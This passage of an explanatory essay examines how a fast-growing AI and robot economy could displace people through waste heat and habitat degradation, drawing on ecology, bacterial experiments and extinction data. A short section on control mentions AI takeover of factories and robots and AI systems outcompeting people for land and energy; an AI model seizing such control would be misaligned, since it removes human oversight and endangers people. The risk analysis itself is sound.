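# Waste heat and habitat degradation from rapid AI-driven industrial expansion

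## How could industrial growth harm people without anyone intending it?

Waste heat and habitat degradation are possible harms of an economy in which AI systems and robots do most of the work. Such an economy could grow much faster than today's, and that growth could displace people in two ways without anyone intending harm. Machines could take resources people need, such as farmland, fresh water and electricity. Industry could also make the places where people live too hot or polluted for them, even if the farmland and water remain. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario that combines both, in which solar panels replace farmland while pollution harms people but not machines.

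Whether people face shortages or a hotter planet first matters, because income and property protect a person against shortages, up to a point, but much less against the heat.

### Competition and damage to a habitat

Ecologists' terms for how one population harms another fit this problem well. In exploitative competition, one population harms another by using up a resource that both need, even if the two never come into contact. *Microbial Interactions in Food Fermentation* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in yogurt, which two species of bacteria make together. One grows fast at the start and needs a lot of nitrogen. The other tolerates acid better, becomes more active as the milk sours, and then needs more nitrogen too, so there is not enough for both.

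In interference competition, one population harms another directly, for example by fighting, holding territory or releasing toxins. Some bacteria in sourdough secrete bacteriocins, proteins that stop the growth of other bacteria, including several that cause food poisoning.

Habitat degradation is a change to the physical environment that makes it less fit for a population, whether or not any resource runs short. A stream below a new housing estate may carry as much water as before, but its trout die out if the water becomes warmer and muddier. The glossary entry *habitat degradation* from IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, includes natural causes such as drought and heat as well as farming, forestry and the growth of cities.

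By-products are harder to classify. Ecologists usually count released toxins as interference, but they mean toxins that benefit the producer. Gorter, Tabares-Mafla and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition*, tested how far toxin production depends on having a rival. They grew a toxin-making strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* through ten rounds of transfer, either alone or with one of three other strains that its toxins harm. The bacteria grown alone became less able to inhibit the other strains. Those grown with a rival became more harmful to one strain, less harmful to another and did not change towards the third. Making a toxin uses resources, and evolution tends to remove it where it no longer benefits the producer.

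A factory gains nothing when its waste heat harms people, and it cannot save money by ceasing to give off heat, because its work unavoidably produces it. Ecologists use the word amensalism for harm that leaves the one causing it unaffected. Liu and colleagues give the example of kimchi, in which lactic acid bacteria turn the cabbage sour and the acid stops *Escherichia coli* from growing. Ecologists use the term loosely, though. The same review also applies it to yeasts in a Chinese liquor that suppress bacteria and become dominant as a result, which looks like a gain for the yeasts. *Thermodynamic constraints on the assembly and diversity of microbial ecosystems*, a modelling study, uses the word "pollution" when one species' waste product inhibits another, and *Chemically Mediated Plant–Plant Interactions* treats the release of harmful chemicals by plants as distinct from competition.

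Waste heat and most industrial pollution are amensal in origin, meaning that they degrade the human habitat without benefiting whoever produces them. If the machines' owners came to profit from the land that people had to leave, the same heat would start to look like interference, because the owners would then benefit from the harm.

A population can do harm by consuming resources and releasing harmful by-products at the same time. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, compares automated industry to an algal bloom. The algae take in sunlight and material from the surrounding sea, and as a side effect they sometimes produce toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers.

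### What an industrial explosion is

None of this would be pressing if industry kept growing at a few per cent a year. The concern is an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, so that the growth of physical industry reinforces itself. The research group Forethought set out the idea in a short note, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The independent researcher Carl Shulman had already made much the same case in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever human minds can do.

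The argument is that labour now limits industrial growth. A firm that builds a second factory needs a second workforce, but the human population grows by only about 1% a year. If factories multiply faster than workers, each new factory is worth less than the last. Cheap AI labour removes this limit in two steps. AI first does the design, management and research. It then provides good control of robots, which Shulman considers the main thing that robotics lacks, so that robots can do the manual work. Industry can then make every input it needs, including workers.

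Shulman gives the example of a chip that cost about $30,000 at the time of the interview and could do roughly as much computing as a human brain. If software let it do the work of a professional paid $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours. At such returns, investors would keep buying chips and robots until something other than labour ran short.

Forethought divides the process into stages. At first people still do the manual work, but AI directs them, for instance by using phones and cameras to advise each worker in real time. Forethought estimates that this would raise output about tenfold, with a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as people who have lost office jobs move into manual work. Robots then take over the manual work. A set of factories, in which machines make parts for other machines, must together be able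 to produce another such set, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Forethought roughly estimates that the number of robots would double in about a year at first, and faster later as practice made robots cheaper. In the last stage, very small machines would do the building, because small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves faster than large ones.

There are reasons for doubt. Forethought call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. They also accept that if one kind of machine or infrastructure stayed slow to build, it could hold up the rest. An older objection is that computers have increased the amount of arithmetic the world does by a factor of billions without making economies grow faster. Shulman answers that arithmetic is one narrow task, and that more of it became less and less valuable while everything else stayed scarce.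 That answer works only if AI and robots come to do nearly all tasks. If mining, repairs or building permits still had to wait for people, those delays would continue to limit growth.

Governments might also refuse to allow so much building. Shulman thinks it would still go ahead if a few places allowed it, since those countries could become many times richer than their neighbours and perhaps stronger in war. This seems right about the incentive, but it leaves open how long other countries would go without intervening.

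Growth of this kind would end when it ran into a limit that factories cannot expand. Shulman names metals, places to put solar panels, and Earth's capacity to get rid of heat.

### Power, energy and heat

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. It is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule of energy per second. A human body uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Power use for the whole world is easier to express in terawatts (a trillion watts) or petawatts (a thousand terawatts).

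World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or a little over 2,000 watts for each person alive. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 200 petawatts (200,000 terawatts), and Shulman imagines a machine economy that harvests 5% or 10% of it, roughly 500 to 1,000 times present energy use.

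Nearly all of this energy ends as heat, partly because some is lost when it is converted into work. When an engine or a power station turns energy E into work with efficiency η, the remaining (1 − η)E leaves as waste heat. For engines that run on heat, η cannot exceed 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H and T_C are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. A plant working between 800 and 300 kelvin (527 and 27 degrees Celsius) can therefore turn at most 62.5% of its heat into work, and real plants do worse. In a foreword to the Energy Institute review, the head of the energy think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat.

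The useful third of the energy also becomes heat a little later. A moving car warms its brakes, its tyres and the air. A computer chip turns its electricity into heat as it calculates, and lamplight warms the walls it falls on. Small amounts do not become heat, such as the energy stored in freshly made aluminium or carried into space by radio waves. Better efficiency therefore reduces the energy a task needs but hardly changes the share that becomes heat.

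The source of the energy matters more. Burning coal and gas or splitting uranium turns stored energy into extra heat that the planet must radiate away. Wind and hydropower use solar energy that would have become heat anyway. Solar panels fall in between. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) explains that dark panels absorb some sunlight that paler ground would have reflected to space, and only that extra sunlight adds heat to the planet.

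Researchers compare waste heat with other influences on climate by averaging it over Earth's whole surface, so that 1 watt per square metre equals about 510 terawatts. Balbi and Lingam estimate today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Waste heat is therefore minor now, except in some large cities. But it grows in step with energy use, and ending carbon emissions would not eliminate it. A petawatt of nuclear power would add about 2 watts per square metre, not far below the present greenhouse figure.

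### Who decides how large industry becomes

Somebody might stop the growth before it did serious harm. Whether anybody could, and would want to, depends on who controls the machines.

If people stay in control, governments and owners can decide how much industry Earth should hold, and accept what they give up by having less. Shulman expects heat release to become a global issue, as climate change is now, and suggests that states might receive quotas for it. Industries that use a lot of energy but deliver only information, such as computing, could move into space. But people in control may still choose not to limit the harm. Critch and Russell describe a type of risk they call "willful indifference", in which the makers of an AI technology knowingly accept pollution or resource depletion in exchange for profit or influence.

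Control might instead pass to one AI system, or to a group of AI systems that act together. Forethought points out that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of newly built factories and robots, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. Shulman considers a takeover a serious risk, though not his central expectation, and thinks that AIs in charge might expand industry just as people would. A unified controller could at least set a limit and keep to it, since no rival would build past that limit. The outcome for people would then depend on whether the AI cared about their survival or had its own reasons to keep Earth cool.

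It is also possible that nobody controls the machine economy's overall growth, because many competing firms, states or AI systems each run part of it. Critch and Russell call this kind of problem "diffusion of responsibility". Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. In their fictional example, firms automate one after another because the slower ones fail. The automated firms eventually trade mostly among themselves, in a closed loop of mining, building, transport and manufacturing that does not depend on people. The loop ends up using up farmland and drinking water and damaging the climate, and by then people depend on it too heavily to switch it off easily.

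Industrial growth could harm people without anyone seizing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes armies and companies handing over more and more decisions to AI because those that do not would fall behind, until people have no effective control left. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the shortage that could follow, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become too expensive for people even though the economy is rich by its own measures.

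Waste heat makes restraint harder because a firm that adds a terawatt of capacity keeps all the output but suffers only a small part of the warming. If it holds back, a competitor may build the same plant. States face the same problem. Shulman thinks fear of a rival's military lead would be the strongest pressure against slowing down, though he has some hope of agreement between the great powers.

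Control affects both whether people are harmed and which harm comes first. If people had to bid against machines for land and power, they could lose their food supply while waste heat was still trivial. Even if someone set aside enough land and power for them, growth could continue elsewhere on Earth until the heat reached them. It is unclear whether shortages or side effects would exclude people first, and at how many terawatts.

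## How does one population exclude another by changing its environment?

A small mathematical model shows how a shortage differs from a damaged environment. Let H be the number of people, M the number of machines, R the amount of a resource that both use, and E an environmental stress that the machines cause, such as extra heat. Two equations describe how H and E change over time:

dH/dt = H[g(R) − d(E)]

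dE/dt = aM − bE

In the first equation, g(R) is the birth rate, which falls when the resource runs short, and d(E) is the death rate, which rises with the stress. The population grows as long as births exceed deaths. In the second equation, each machine adds stress at a rate a, and the environment removes a fraction b of the stress each year, for instance when wind disperses smoke or the planet radiates heat into space. If the number of machines stops changing, E settles at aM/b, where the two effects balance.

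For a shortage to exclude people, R must fall until g(R) is below d(0), the death rate in an undamaged environment. Degradation can exclude them while R is still plentiful, if E stays above the critical level Ec at which d(Ec) = g(R). Extra food would not save people then, because the birth rate of a well-fed population does not keep rising with the food supply. Other resources might help more, since a rich population can lower its death rate at a given level of stress by buying cooling or clean water, but the model does not include this effect.

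### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the birth rate g is 0.03 a year and the death rate d is 0.01 + 0.005E, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.1. Births equal deaths when 0.005E = 0.02, so Ec is 4. The number of machines that keeps the stress at that level is bEc/a = 0.1 × 4/0.02 = 20.

If the number of machines stops growing at 15, E settles at 3, the death rate is 2.5% a year, and the population still grows by 0.5% a year. If the number stops at 30, E settles at 6, the death rate is 4%, and the population shrinks by 1% a year until nobody is left, even though it has as much food as before. Doubling from 15 machines to 30 would take about a year at the early pace that Forethought estimated for robots.

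The harm is also delayed. If 30 machines start up together in a clean environment, E takes about 11 years to reach 4, and the population grows by about 9% in that time. The population returns to its original size after about 28 years and falls to half that size after about 99.

Fast growth makes this delay more dangerous. If the number of machines has been doubling every year for some time, there are already about 159 machines when E reaches 4. Even if nobody built another machine after that, E would keep rising to almost 32, and people would die more than five times as fast as they were born. The figures depend on the example, but some delay occurs whenever a stress takes time to build up.

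Shortage and stress also make each other worse. Without stress, a shortage would have to cut the birth rate from 0.03 to below 0.01 before people died out. But a shortage that cut the birth rate only to 0.02 would lower Ec from 4 to 2, and 10 machines would be enough to reach it.

### What the polluter can tolerate

So far the example has treated the number of machines as given, but the stress might harm the machines too. Suppose they gradually stop multiplying as E approaches their own limit. If that limit is 3, their number levels off at 15 and people survive. If it is 6, their number levels off at 30 and people die out. A polluter can therefore exclude a competitor only if it tolerates more of the stress than the competitor does, and only if nothing else stops it first, such as a lack of metal or a decision by its owners. Competition for a resource follows a different rule. The species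 that can live on the least of the resource wins, because it depletes the supply below what its competitors need. *Competitive interactions between a nonmycorrhizal invasive plant, Alliaria petiolata* (Poon and Maherali, 2015) applies this rule to soil nutrients.

Harming a competitor can also use up a species' energy or other resources, and this loss may stop the species before the stress does. In 1974 the ecologists Ted Case and Michael Gilpin treated exploitation and interference as separate parts of competition. In 2002 Priyanga Amarasekare modelled species that do both. In her model, two species cannot coexist through interference that uses up their own resources, such as defending territory or making toxins, unless they also benefit from another kind of interference, such as eating each other. She also predicted that a successful invader would be better than the native species at using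 resources and would harm them strongly while losing little or nothing itself. Data on invasive plants and vertebrates support this prediction.

An automated economy could fit that description closely. It might use land and energy more productively than people do, and releasing its waste heat would take no extra resources, unlike making a bacterial toxin.

### Bacteria that change the acidity around them

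Bacteria are useful for testing these ideas because experimenters can grow many generations in days and change one condition at a time. Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, studied pH, a measure of acidity. A pH of 7 is neutral, lower values are acidic and higher values are alkaline. They first grew 119 strains of bacteria, all from one grain of soil weighing about a milligram, in a liquid containing glucose, which bacteria can turn into acids, and urea, which they can turn into alkaline ammonia. Nearly every strain changed the pH.

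They then chose four laboratory species that differ in how they change the pH and in which pH suits them. *Lactobacillus plantarum* makes its surroundings acidic, *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* makes its surroundings alkaline, and each grows best in the conditions it creates. The other two species harm themselves by changing the pH. *Pseudomonas veronii* makes the liquid alkaline although it grows best in acid, and *Serratia marcescens* makes it acidic although it tolerates alkaline conditions better.

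Ratzke and Gore wrote a model much like the one above to predict what would happen when two species grew together. Each species grows fastest at its preferred pH and dies if the pH is too far from it, and each raises or lowers the pH in proportion to its numbers. The species do not compete for food in the model. Ratzke and Gore then grew the pairs in small wells and moved a sample of each culture into fresh liquid every day.

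*L. plantarum* and *C. ammoniagenes* each create conditions that suit themselves and harm the other. Ratzke and Gore started them in mixtures that ranged from 1% of one species to 99%. The species that began with larger numbers drove the other extinct. When the experimenters left out the glucose and urea, the pH hardly changed and both species survived. This is strong evidence that the exclusion came from the change in pH and not from a shortage. Glucose and urea are food, so removing them should have made competition for food worse. (The liquid still contained a little yeast extract and soy, so the bacteria had something to live on.)

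A species that excludes a competitor by polluting their shared environment survives only if it can tolerate the pollution itself. When *P. veronii* was grown with *L. plantarum*, it made the liquid so alkaline that *L. plantarum* died, and then *P. veronii* died too. When the experimenters added more buffer, a chemical that resists changes in pH, *P. veronii* survived and still outcompeted *L. plantarum*.

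Changing the environment can also help another species. *L. plantarum* could not survive alone in a very alkaline liquid, but it survived when *S. marcescens* made the liquid more acidic. *S. marcescens* could also keep *P. veronii* from killing itself, because the two species change the pH in opposite directions. In the model, two species that would each die alone can sometimes survive together, but Ratzke and Gore could not produce this result in the laboratory.

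They picked species with clear and opposite effects and adjusted the liquid and the procedure for each pair, so their experiments don't show how common this kind of interaction is among microbes. Evidence from other bacteria suggests that acidity matters a good deal but is not the only factor. *Systematic profiling of growth interactions in human gut microbiome species* describes a test in which researchers grew gut bacteria in liquid that other strains had already used. The pH of the used liquid predicted how well the next strain grew, with a correlation of 0.54, so pH accounted for a little under a third of the variation in growth.

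### Populations that kill themselves

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, found that some bacteria pollute their own environment until it kills them. The researchers grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid with 1% glucose. The bacteria multiplied and released acids until the pH fell from neutral to about 4, which they cannot survive. After 24 hours, the researchers found no living cells. With ten times as much buffer, the population survived.

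The same population also survived if it grew more slowly. Giving it less sugar saved it, as did moderate doses of alcohol, salt or the antibiotic kanamycin, all of which normally harm bacteria. At an intermediate amount of buffer, populations that started dense died within a day, while those that started sparse grew and survived. When the experimenters diluted the survivors into fresh liquid each day, the population swung between high and low numbers, because a large population one day left few survivors for the next.

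Ratzke and colleagues also tested how common this is. From the 119 soil strains, they chose those that changed the pH most and compared their growth with little and with plenty of buffer. Of the 21 strains in the results, five died with little buffer but grew with more. Four others grew more slowly with little buffer, eleven grew about equally well either way, and one grew better with little. About a quarter of these strains could therefore kill themselves, but the share among soil bacteria in general is probably lower, since the experimenters had selected for large pH changes.

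Ratzke and colleagues suggest that evolution has not removed this harmful trait because a bacterium that consumes glucose quickly gains an advantage over its slower neighbours, while the acid harms all of them. A bacterium that consumed glucose more slowly would get less food and still suffer from its neighbours' acid. They have not tested this explanation, but a firm that limits its own waste heat while its competitors keep building faces the same kind of problem.

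In the worked example, a low tolerance among machines would therefore not reliably protect people. If the machines' limit were 3 and they approached it slowly, E would never reach 4, the critical level for people. But machines that multiplied quickly and were harmed only after a delay could pass their own limit and then the human one before they stopped, much as *Paenibacillus* goes straight from growth to death without levelling off.

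### Whether plant toxins matter in the field

Bacteria in a small well cannot escape what their neighbours release. In open ground, rain, soil and other organisms can dilute or destroy a harmful substance, so plants are a harder test of whether one population can exclude another this way. Ecologists call it allelopathy when a plant releases chemicals that affect other plants, usually for the worse.

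One of the best-studied cases is garlic mustard (*Alliaria petiolata*), a European herb that has spread through North American forests. Many trees there depend on fungi that live in their roots and supply them with nutrients. Garlic mustard has no such fungi, and it produces chemicals that are toxic to them. In *Invasive Plant Suppresses the Growth of Native Tree Seedlings by Disrupting Belowground Mutualisms*, researchers planted seedlings of sugar maple, red maple and white ash in forest soil where garlic mustard had grown and in similar soil where it had not. They also sterilised some of each soil, which killed any fungi in it.

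The tree seedlings had almost no fungi in their roots and grew more slowly in soil where garlic mustard had grown. They did about as badly in sterilised soil, whether or not it had held garlic mustard. Direct poisoning would not explain the poor growth in sterilised soil that had never held the plant, so garlic mustard's chemicals seem to have harmed the trees by killing their fungi. Garlic mustard could tolerate the loss because it did not need the fungi.

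This does not show that garlic mustard can take over a forest by these means alone. *Mutualism-disrupting allelopathic invader drives carbon stress and vital rate decline* notes that in pot experiments, garlic mustard competed no better than three of the four species tested against it. Deer also help it by preferring to eat native plants. When researchers fenced deer out of invaded sites, garlic mustard quickly became less common.

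Ecologists disagree about how often plant toxins matter outside the laboratory. In *Effect of allelopathy on plant performance*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined 384 studies and found that allelopathy reduced plant performance by 25% on average, with wide variation. The effect was smaller in soil where the toxic plant had grown than with liquid extracts of the plant, and it was weaker in longer studies.

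A common laboratory test for allelopathy places seedlings on filter paper soaked in the suspected toxin. *Taking Ecological Function Seriously* argues that a harmful effect in this test is not enough to show allelopathy. In real soil, the chemical can stick to particles, and microbes can break it down until too little is left to do harm. In the model above, soil raises b, so the same release of toxin produces less stress. The review *Impacts of the Invasive Impatiens glandulifera* reports that extracts of Himalayan balsam, an invasive plant in Europe, strongly inhibited other species in the laboratory, but that in a field trial more seeds sprouted from invaded soil than from uninvaded soil.

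The sharpest dispute was over whether catechin, a chemical released by spotted knapweed's roots, explained the plant's spread in North America. A 2003 paper in *Science* reported high and consistent levels of catechin in soil, which would have made this explanation convincing. *Soil Biota Reduce Allelopathic Effects of the Invasive Eupatorium adenophorum* recounts that, according to a later correction, those levels could not be reproduced. The hypothesis still had some support after the correction. *Phytotoxic Effects of (±)-Catechin In vitro, in Soil, and in the Field* cites harmful effects of catechin in the laboratory, in field soils and in the field.

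Some experiments avoid the weakness of the filter-paper method. Arroyo, Pueyo and colleagues planted seeds and young plants of three species under a toxic shrub in north-east Spain and followed them for two years (*Evidence for chemical interference effect of an allelopathic plant*, 2018). In some plots they mixed activated carbon, which binds the shrub's toxins, into the soil to separate the effect of the toxins from the effects of shade and competition for water. Hierro and Callaway reviewed the wider literature and concluded that allelopathy has broad effects on where plants grow and which species live together, although most studies record an effect without establishing its mechanism (*The ecological importance of allelopathy*, 2021).

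It seems safe to conclude that plants can harm their neighbours chemically in the field, but there is much less evidence that they often exclude them by this means alone. The amount of a by-product a population releases is a poor guide to the harm it does unless we also know how fast the surroundings remove it. Soil microbes can break down a toxin, whereas heat remains until it leaves the Earth as radiation.

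### Organisms as engineers of their habitat

Many species change their surroundings without releasing poison. In *Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers*, Jones, Lawton and Shachak (1994) named them ecosystem engineers, which they defined as organisms that change the physical state of living or non-living material and so alter the resources available to other species. The usual example is a beaver that dams a stream. The pond drowns trees and removes the fast, shallow water that some fish need, but it creates a habitat for frogs and water plants. Before 1994, ecology textbooks had mostly concentrated on competition and on who eats whom, and had rarely counted such changes among the main forces that shape an ecosystem.

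The concept of ecosystem engineering fits industry well because the engineer need not compete with the species it affects or gain from harming them. It also makes degradation and shortage harder to separate. A beaver physically changes the habitat, and some species then run out of something they need. A hotter climate could do the same to people by drying out farmland, even if machines used none of the land or water.

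### The rise of oxygen

The largest known case of a by-product changing the whole planet began with cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. For a long time, almost no oxygen stayed in the air. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* reports signs of temporary rises as early as 2.9 billion years ago, but the lasting rise came only about 2.45 billion years ago. Oxygen then went from at most a few parts per million to roughly 1% of the atmosphere. It took so long to build up because the early Earth was full of substances that reacted with oxygen and removed it, which means that b, in the terms used above, was high.

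*The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) models how cyanobacteria displaced the previously dominant microbes. Those microbes also lived on sunlight, but they used dissolved iron or similar substances instead of water and released no oxygen. Both groups needed phosphate, and the older microbes took most of it while iron was plentiful. As the supply of iron fell relative to phosphate, cyanobacteria could spread, and their oxygen turned more of the remaining iron into rust.

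In the model, cyanobacteria harm older microbes by producing oxygen, which removes the iron that only the older microbes need. The cyanobacteria do not consume the iron themselves. Oxygen also poisons many microbes that evolved without it, but the model does not include this effect.

The change is gradual if geological processes remove oxygen faster than c(p − 1) and sudden if they remove it more slowly, where c is the reproductive rate of cyanobacteria and p is a measure of how much oxygen they produce. Olejarz and colleagues ran simulations with c and p both set to 10, which puts the threshold at 90 in the model's units. They kept the phosphate supply at 80 and slowly reduced the iron supply from 100 to 60. With oxygen removal at 100, cyanobacteria took over gradually, and their equations imply that both groups could coexist while the iron supply was between about 90 and 83. With removal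 at 80, the takeover was sudden.

A sudden takeover is also hard to reverse. In the same equations, the older microbes lose their dominance when the iron supply drops below about 90, and they cannot regain it until the supply rises above about 99. But in the simpler model of people and machines, surviving people recover as soon as the stress falls below its critical level. If industrial damage behaved more like the rise of oxygen, cutting industry back to a size that was once safe might not be enough for people to recover.

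Some of the displaced microbes survived. *Granick revisited* explains that oxygen and the lack of usable iron would have driven them from the surface into deeper water and the lower layers of microbial mats, where there was less oxygen but also less light. They lost most of their habitat, but their descendants still dominate places that have light and no oxygen.

There is only weak evidence that the rise of oxygen killed a large share of species. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the resulting extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. But it puts oxygen after the rise at around 150 millimetres of mercury, close to today's level and far above the estimate of 1% of the atmosphere. *Adaptation to life on land at high O2* says oxygen stayed low for almost two billion years, which would have given many microbes time to adapt or retreat.

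*Macroevolutionary constraints on global microbial diversity* calls a mass extinction of microbes likely, citing a 2019 study by Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues. But that study seems to support a different claim. According to Stanford University's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction*, the die-off Hodgskiss's team inferred came a few hundred million years after oxygen levels rose, when they fell sharply.

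Microbes leave few fossils that would show which of them vanished, so a die-off could have happened without leaving a clear record. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, see little evidence for one but think it reasonable to suppose that it happened. They make a stronger case that by-products played a role in two much later marine extinctions, which they link to nutrients that spreading land plants released from the soil.

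## Did humans displace other species by taking their food or by changing their habitat?

Many of the plants and animals that people have driven extinct died out recently enough for biologists to look for the causes, unlike the microbes that oxygen displaced. People have displaced other species mostly by converting land, which takes away food and habitat together, and by killing animals or introducing predators that killed them. Pollution and climate change have so far done less. These losses only partly support the idea that side effects generally do more harm than shortages.

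### What is driving species down now

Biologists sort the human causes of biodiversity loss into five direct drivers: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive species. Direct exploitation means hunting, fishing, logging and the wildlife trade, not exploitative competition. None of the five drivers consists only of leaving other species short of food or other resources.

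In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES estimated that about a million animal and plant species faced extinction. Among the causes, it ranked changes in land and sea use first, followed by direct exploitation, climate change, pollution and invasive species. Watson (2019), who chaired IPBES until that year, told a US House committee that this land-use change was mainly the conversion of native habitat into farmland to feed people.

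Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, tested the ranking statistically. Researchers study climate change more than the other drivers, so counting papers would partly measure research interest. The team therefore used only studies that compared at least two drivers. From 45,162 candidates found in databases, they read 575 in full and kept 163. They then split each study's ranking into pairs of drivers. The more harmful driver in each pair scored 1 and the other 0, or each scored 0.5 if they tied. They gave global studies 15 times as much weight as local ones.

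Each driver's total from these contests could range from 0, if it lost them all, to 4, if it won them all. Land and sea use scored 2.83, direct exploitation 2.46, pollution 1.91, climate change 1.53 and invasive species 1.27. The gap between the top two is not statistically significant, but both are significantly ahead of climate change and invasive species. This order is an average, and nearly 30% of the contests went against it.

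The ranking of the causes of biodiversity loss also differs between habitats. Land-use change is clearly the main cause on land. Pollution ranks second in fresh water, while in the sea direct exploitation ranks first and climate change second. Pollution's high rank in fresh water makes sense because rivers and lakes collect runoff from the surrounding land, and mussels and fish often cannot move elsewhere.

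How well these results support the idea that side effects matter most depends on how we describe a cleared forest. If the land is a resource that people took from other species, taking things ranks first and second, and by-products rank third and fourth. If clearing is damage to a habitat, degradation ranks first. Both descriptions are accurate, so we can't use the ranking to choose between them. Pollution and climate change, which are by-products under either description, have done less harm than the deliberate use of land. Most of the studies cover only the period since 1970, however, and this may change because Jaureguiberry and colleagues think climate change is probably the fastest-growing threat.

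### Why past extinctions had different causes

Most extinctions so far had other causes. Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona examined 912 plant and animal species that went extinct in the past 500 years. According to the university's account, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025), invasive species were the most frequent cause on islands and habitat loss the most important on continents. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of the 912 lived only on islands and that three-quarters of the continental extinctions happened in rivers and lakes.

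Islands hold only about a fifth of plant and animal species, so their share of the losses is far larger than their share of species. Genera, which are groups of closely related species, show the same pattern. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 102 genera lost since 1500, 76% of which lived only on islands.

On many islands the losses began long before 1500. They typically started when people first arrived, which in many archipelagos was thousands of years ago (Matthews 2026, *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity*). Hawaii has lost 70% of its land birds. CREAF (2026), an ecological research centre in Catalonia, blames such losses on invasive species, domestic animals and the clearing of forests for farms and towns.

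Biologists have recorded far more extinctions from invasive species eating native ones than from invasive species competing with them. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) describes how the rosy wolfsnail, a predator that people brought to several Pacific islands to control another introduced snail, wiped out 51 native snail species in less than ten years. Nearly 20% of the plant species growing in North America came from elsewhere, yet there is little or no evidence that they have driven any native plant extinct.

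This is evidence against shortage commonly causing extinction, but not against it causing decline. Extinctions from shortage may also be delayed. Because trees live long and seeds can survive in the soil for years, a plant species may lose its ability to replace itself long before the last plant dies. Ecologists call this an extinction debt. Peh and Bird think it leads people to underestimate the risk that invaders pose to plants, and that nobody can yet estimate how long the delays will be.

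Causes of extinction are also less certain than the percentages make them look. Of 981 extinctions on the Red List, the main international register of threatened species, Peh and Bird attribute 9% to invasive species alone. Invaders definitely, probably or possibly contributed to about another quarter. They count the other 66% as unrelated to invaders, but also say that the cause is known for only about a quarter of extinctions. That 66% probably includes species that nobody watched closely enough to determine why they died out.

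Saban and Wiens compared the extinctions with the threat levels of 163,000 living species and found that past losses were a poor guide to which groups are now at risk. Today, most threatened species live on mainlands and face habitat destruction. Extinction rates among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago. Saban and Wiens found no sign that extinctions from climate change had increased over the past 200 years, although Wiens warns that this does not make climate change harmless.

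The main way people harmed other species thus changed with their activities, from carrying rats and goats between islands to clearing land across continents for crops. If machine industry also changed as it grew, we could not reliably predict its worst harm to people from its first.

### An ape, a sea cow and the Ice Age mammals

Habitat loss probably explains only part of the Bornean orangutan's decline. Orangutans live in trees and eat mostly fruit, and loggers and farmers have cleared much of their lowland forest, a good deal of it for oil palm. In 2018 Maria Voigt and colleagues used counts of orangutan nests to estimate that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 of the apes between 1999 and 2015. Numbers fell fastest where the forest had been cleared, but most of the lost animals came from areas that were still forest, because most orangutans lived there. Voigt's team concluded that killing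 was probably a major cause.

Orangutans suffer from food loss, habitat loss and killing at the same time. When people clear a forest, orangutans lose the fruit they eat and the trees they nest in. Hungry orangutans then feed in gardens and plantations, where people sometimes kill them to protect the crop. Hunters also kill them for meat in uncleared forests.

Steller's sea cow is a clearer case of direct killing. This relative of the manatee, around eight metres long, grazed on kelp in the shallow water around the Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka. The naturalist Georg Steller described it after a shipwreck there in 1741. Fur hunters then stopped at the islands to stock up on its meat, and by 1768 it was extinct. Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley modelled the hunt in 2006 and estimated that the hunters killed sea cows at more than seven times the rate the population could sustain. Many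 wounded animals escaped and died at sea, so the hunters killed more than they needed for meat.

Some biologists suspect that the sea cows also ran short of food. The same hunters killed the islands' sea otters for their fur. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, so with fewer otters, urchins could have eaten the kelp that the sea cows fed on. James Estes and colleagues argued in 2016 that the loss of the otters alone would have driven the sea cow extinct. Turvey and Risley thought this loss was unlikely to have contributed, because hunting was enough to wipe out the sea cows and did so very quickly. If Estes and his colleagues are right, people could have starved the sea cow without eating any kelp, much as cyanobacteria may have deprived older microbes of iron without consuming it.

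The largest losses of mammals are the hardest to explain. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species that have died out in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. The earlier losses include mammoths, giant ground sloths and, in Australia, wombat relatives as heavy as a rhinoceros. The geoscientist Paul Martin argued that hunters killed these animals off as people spread around the world.

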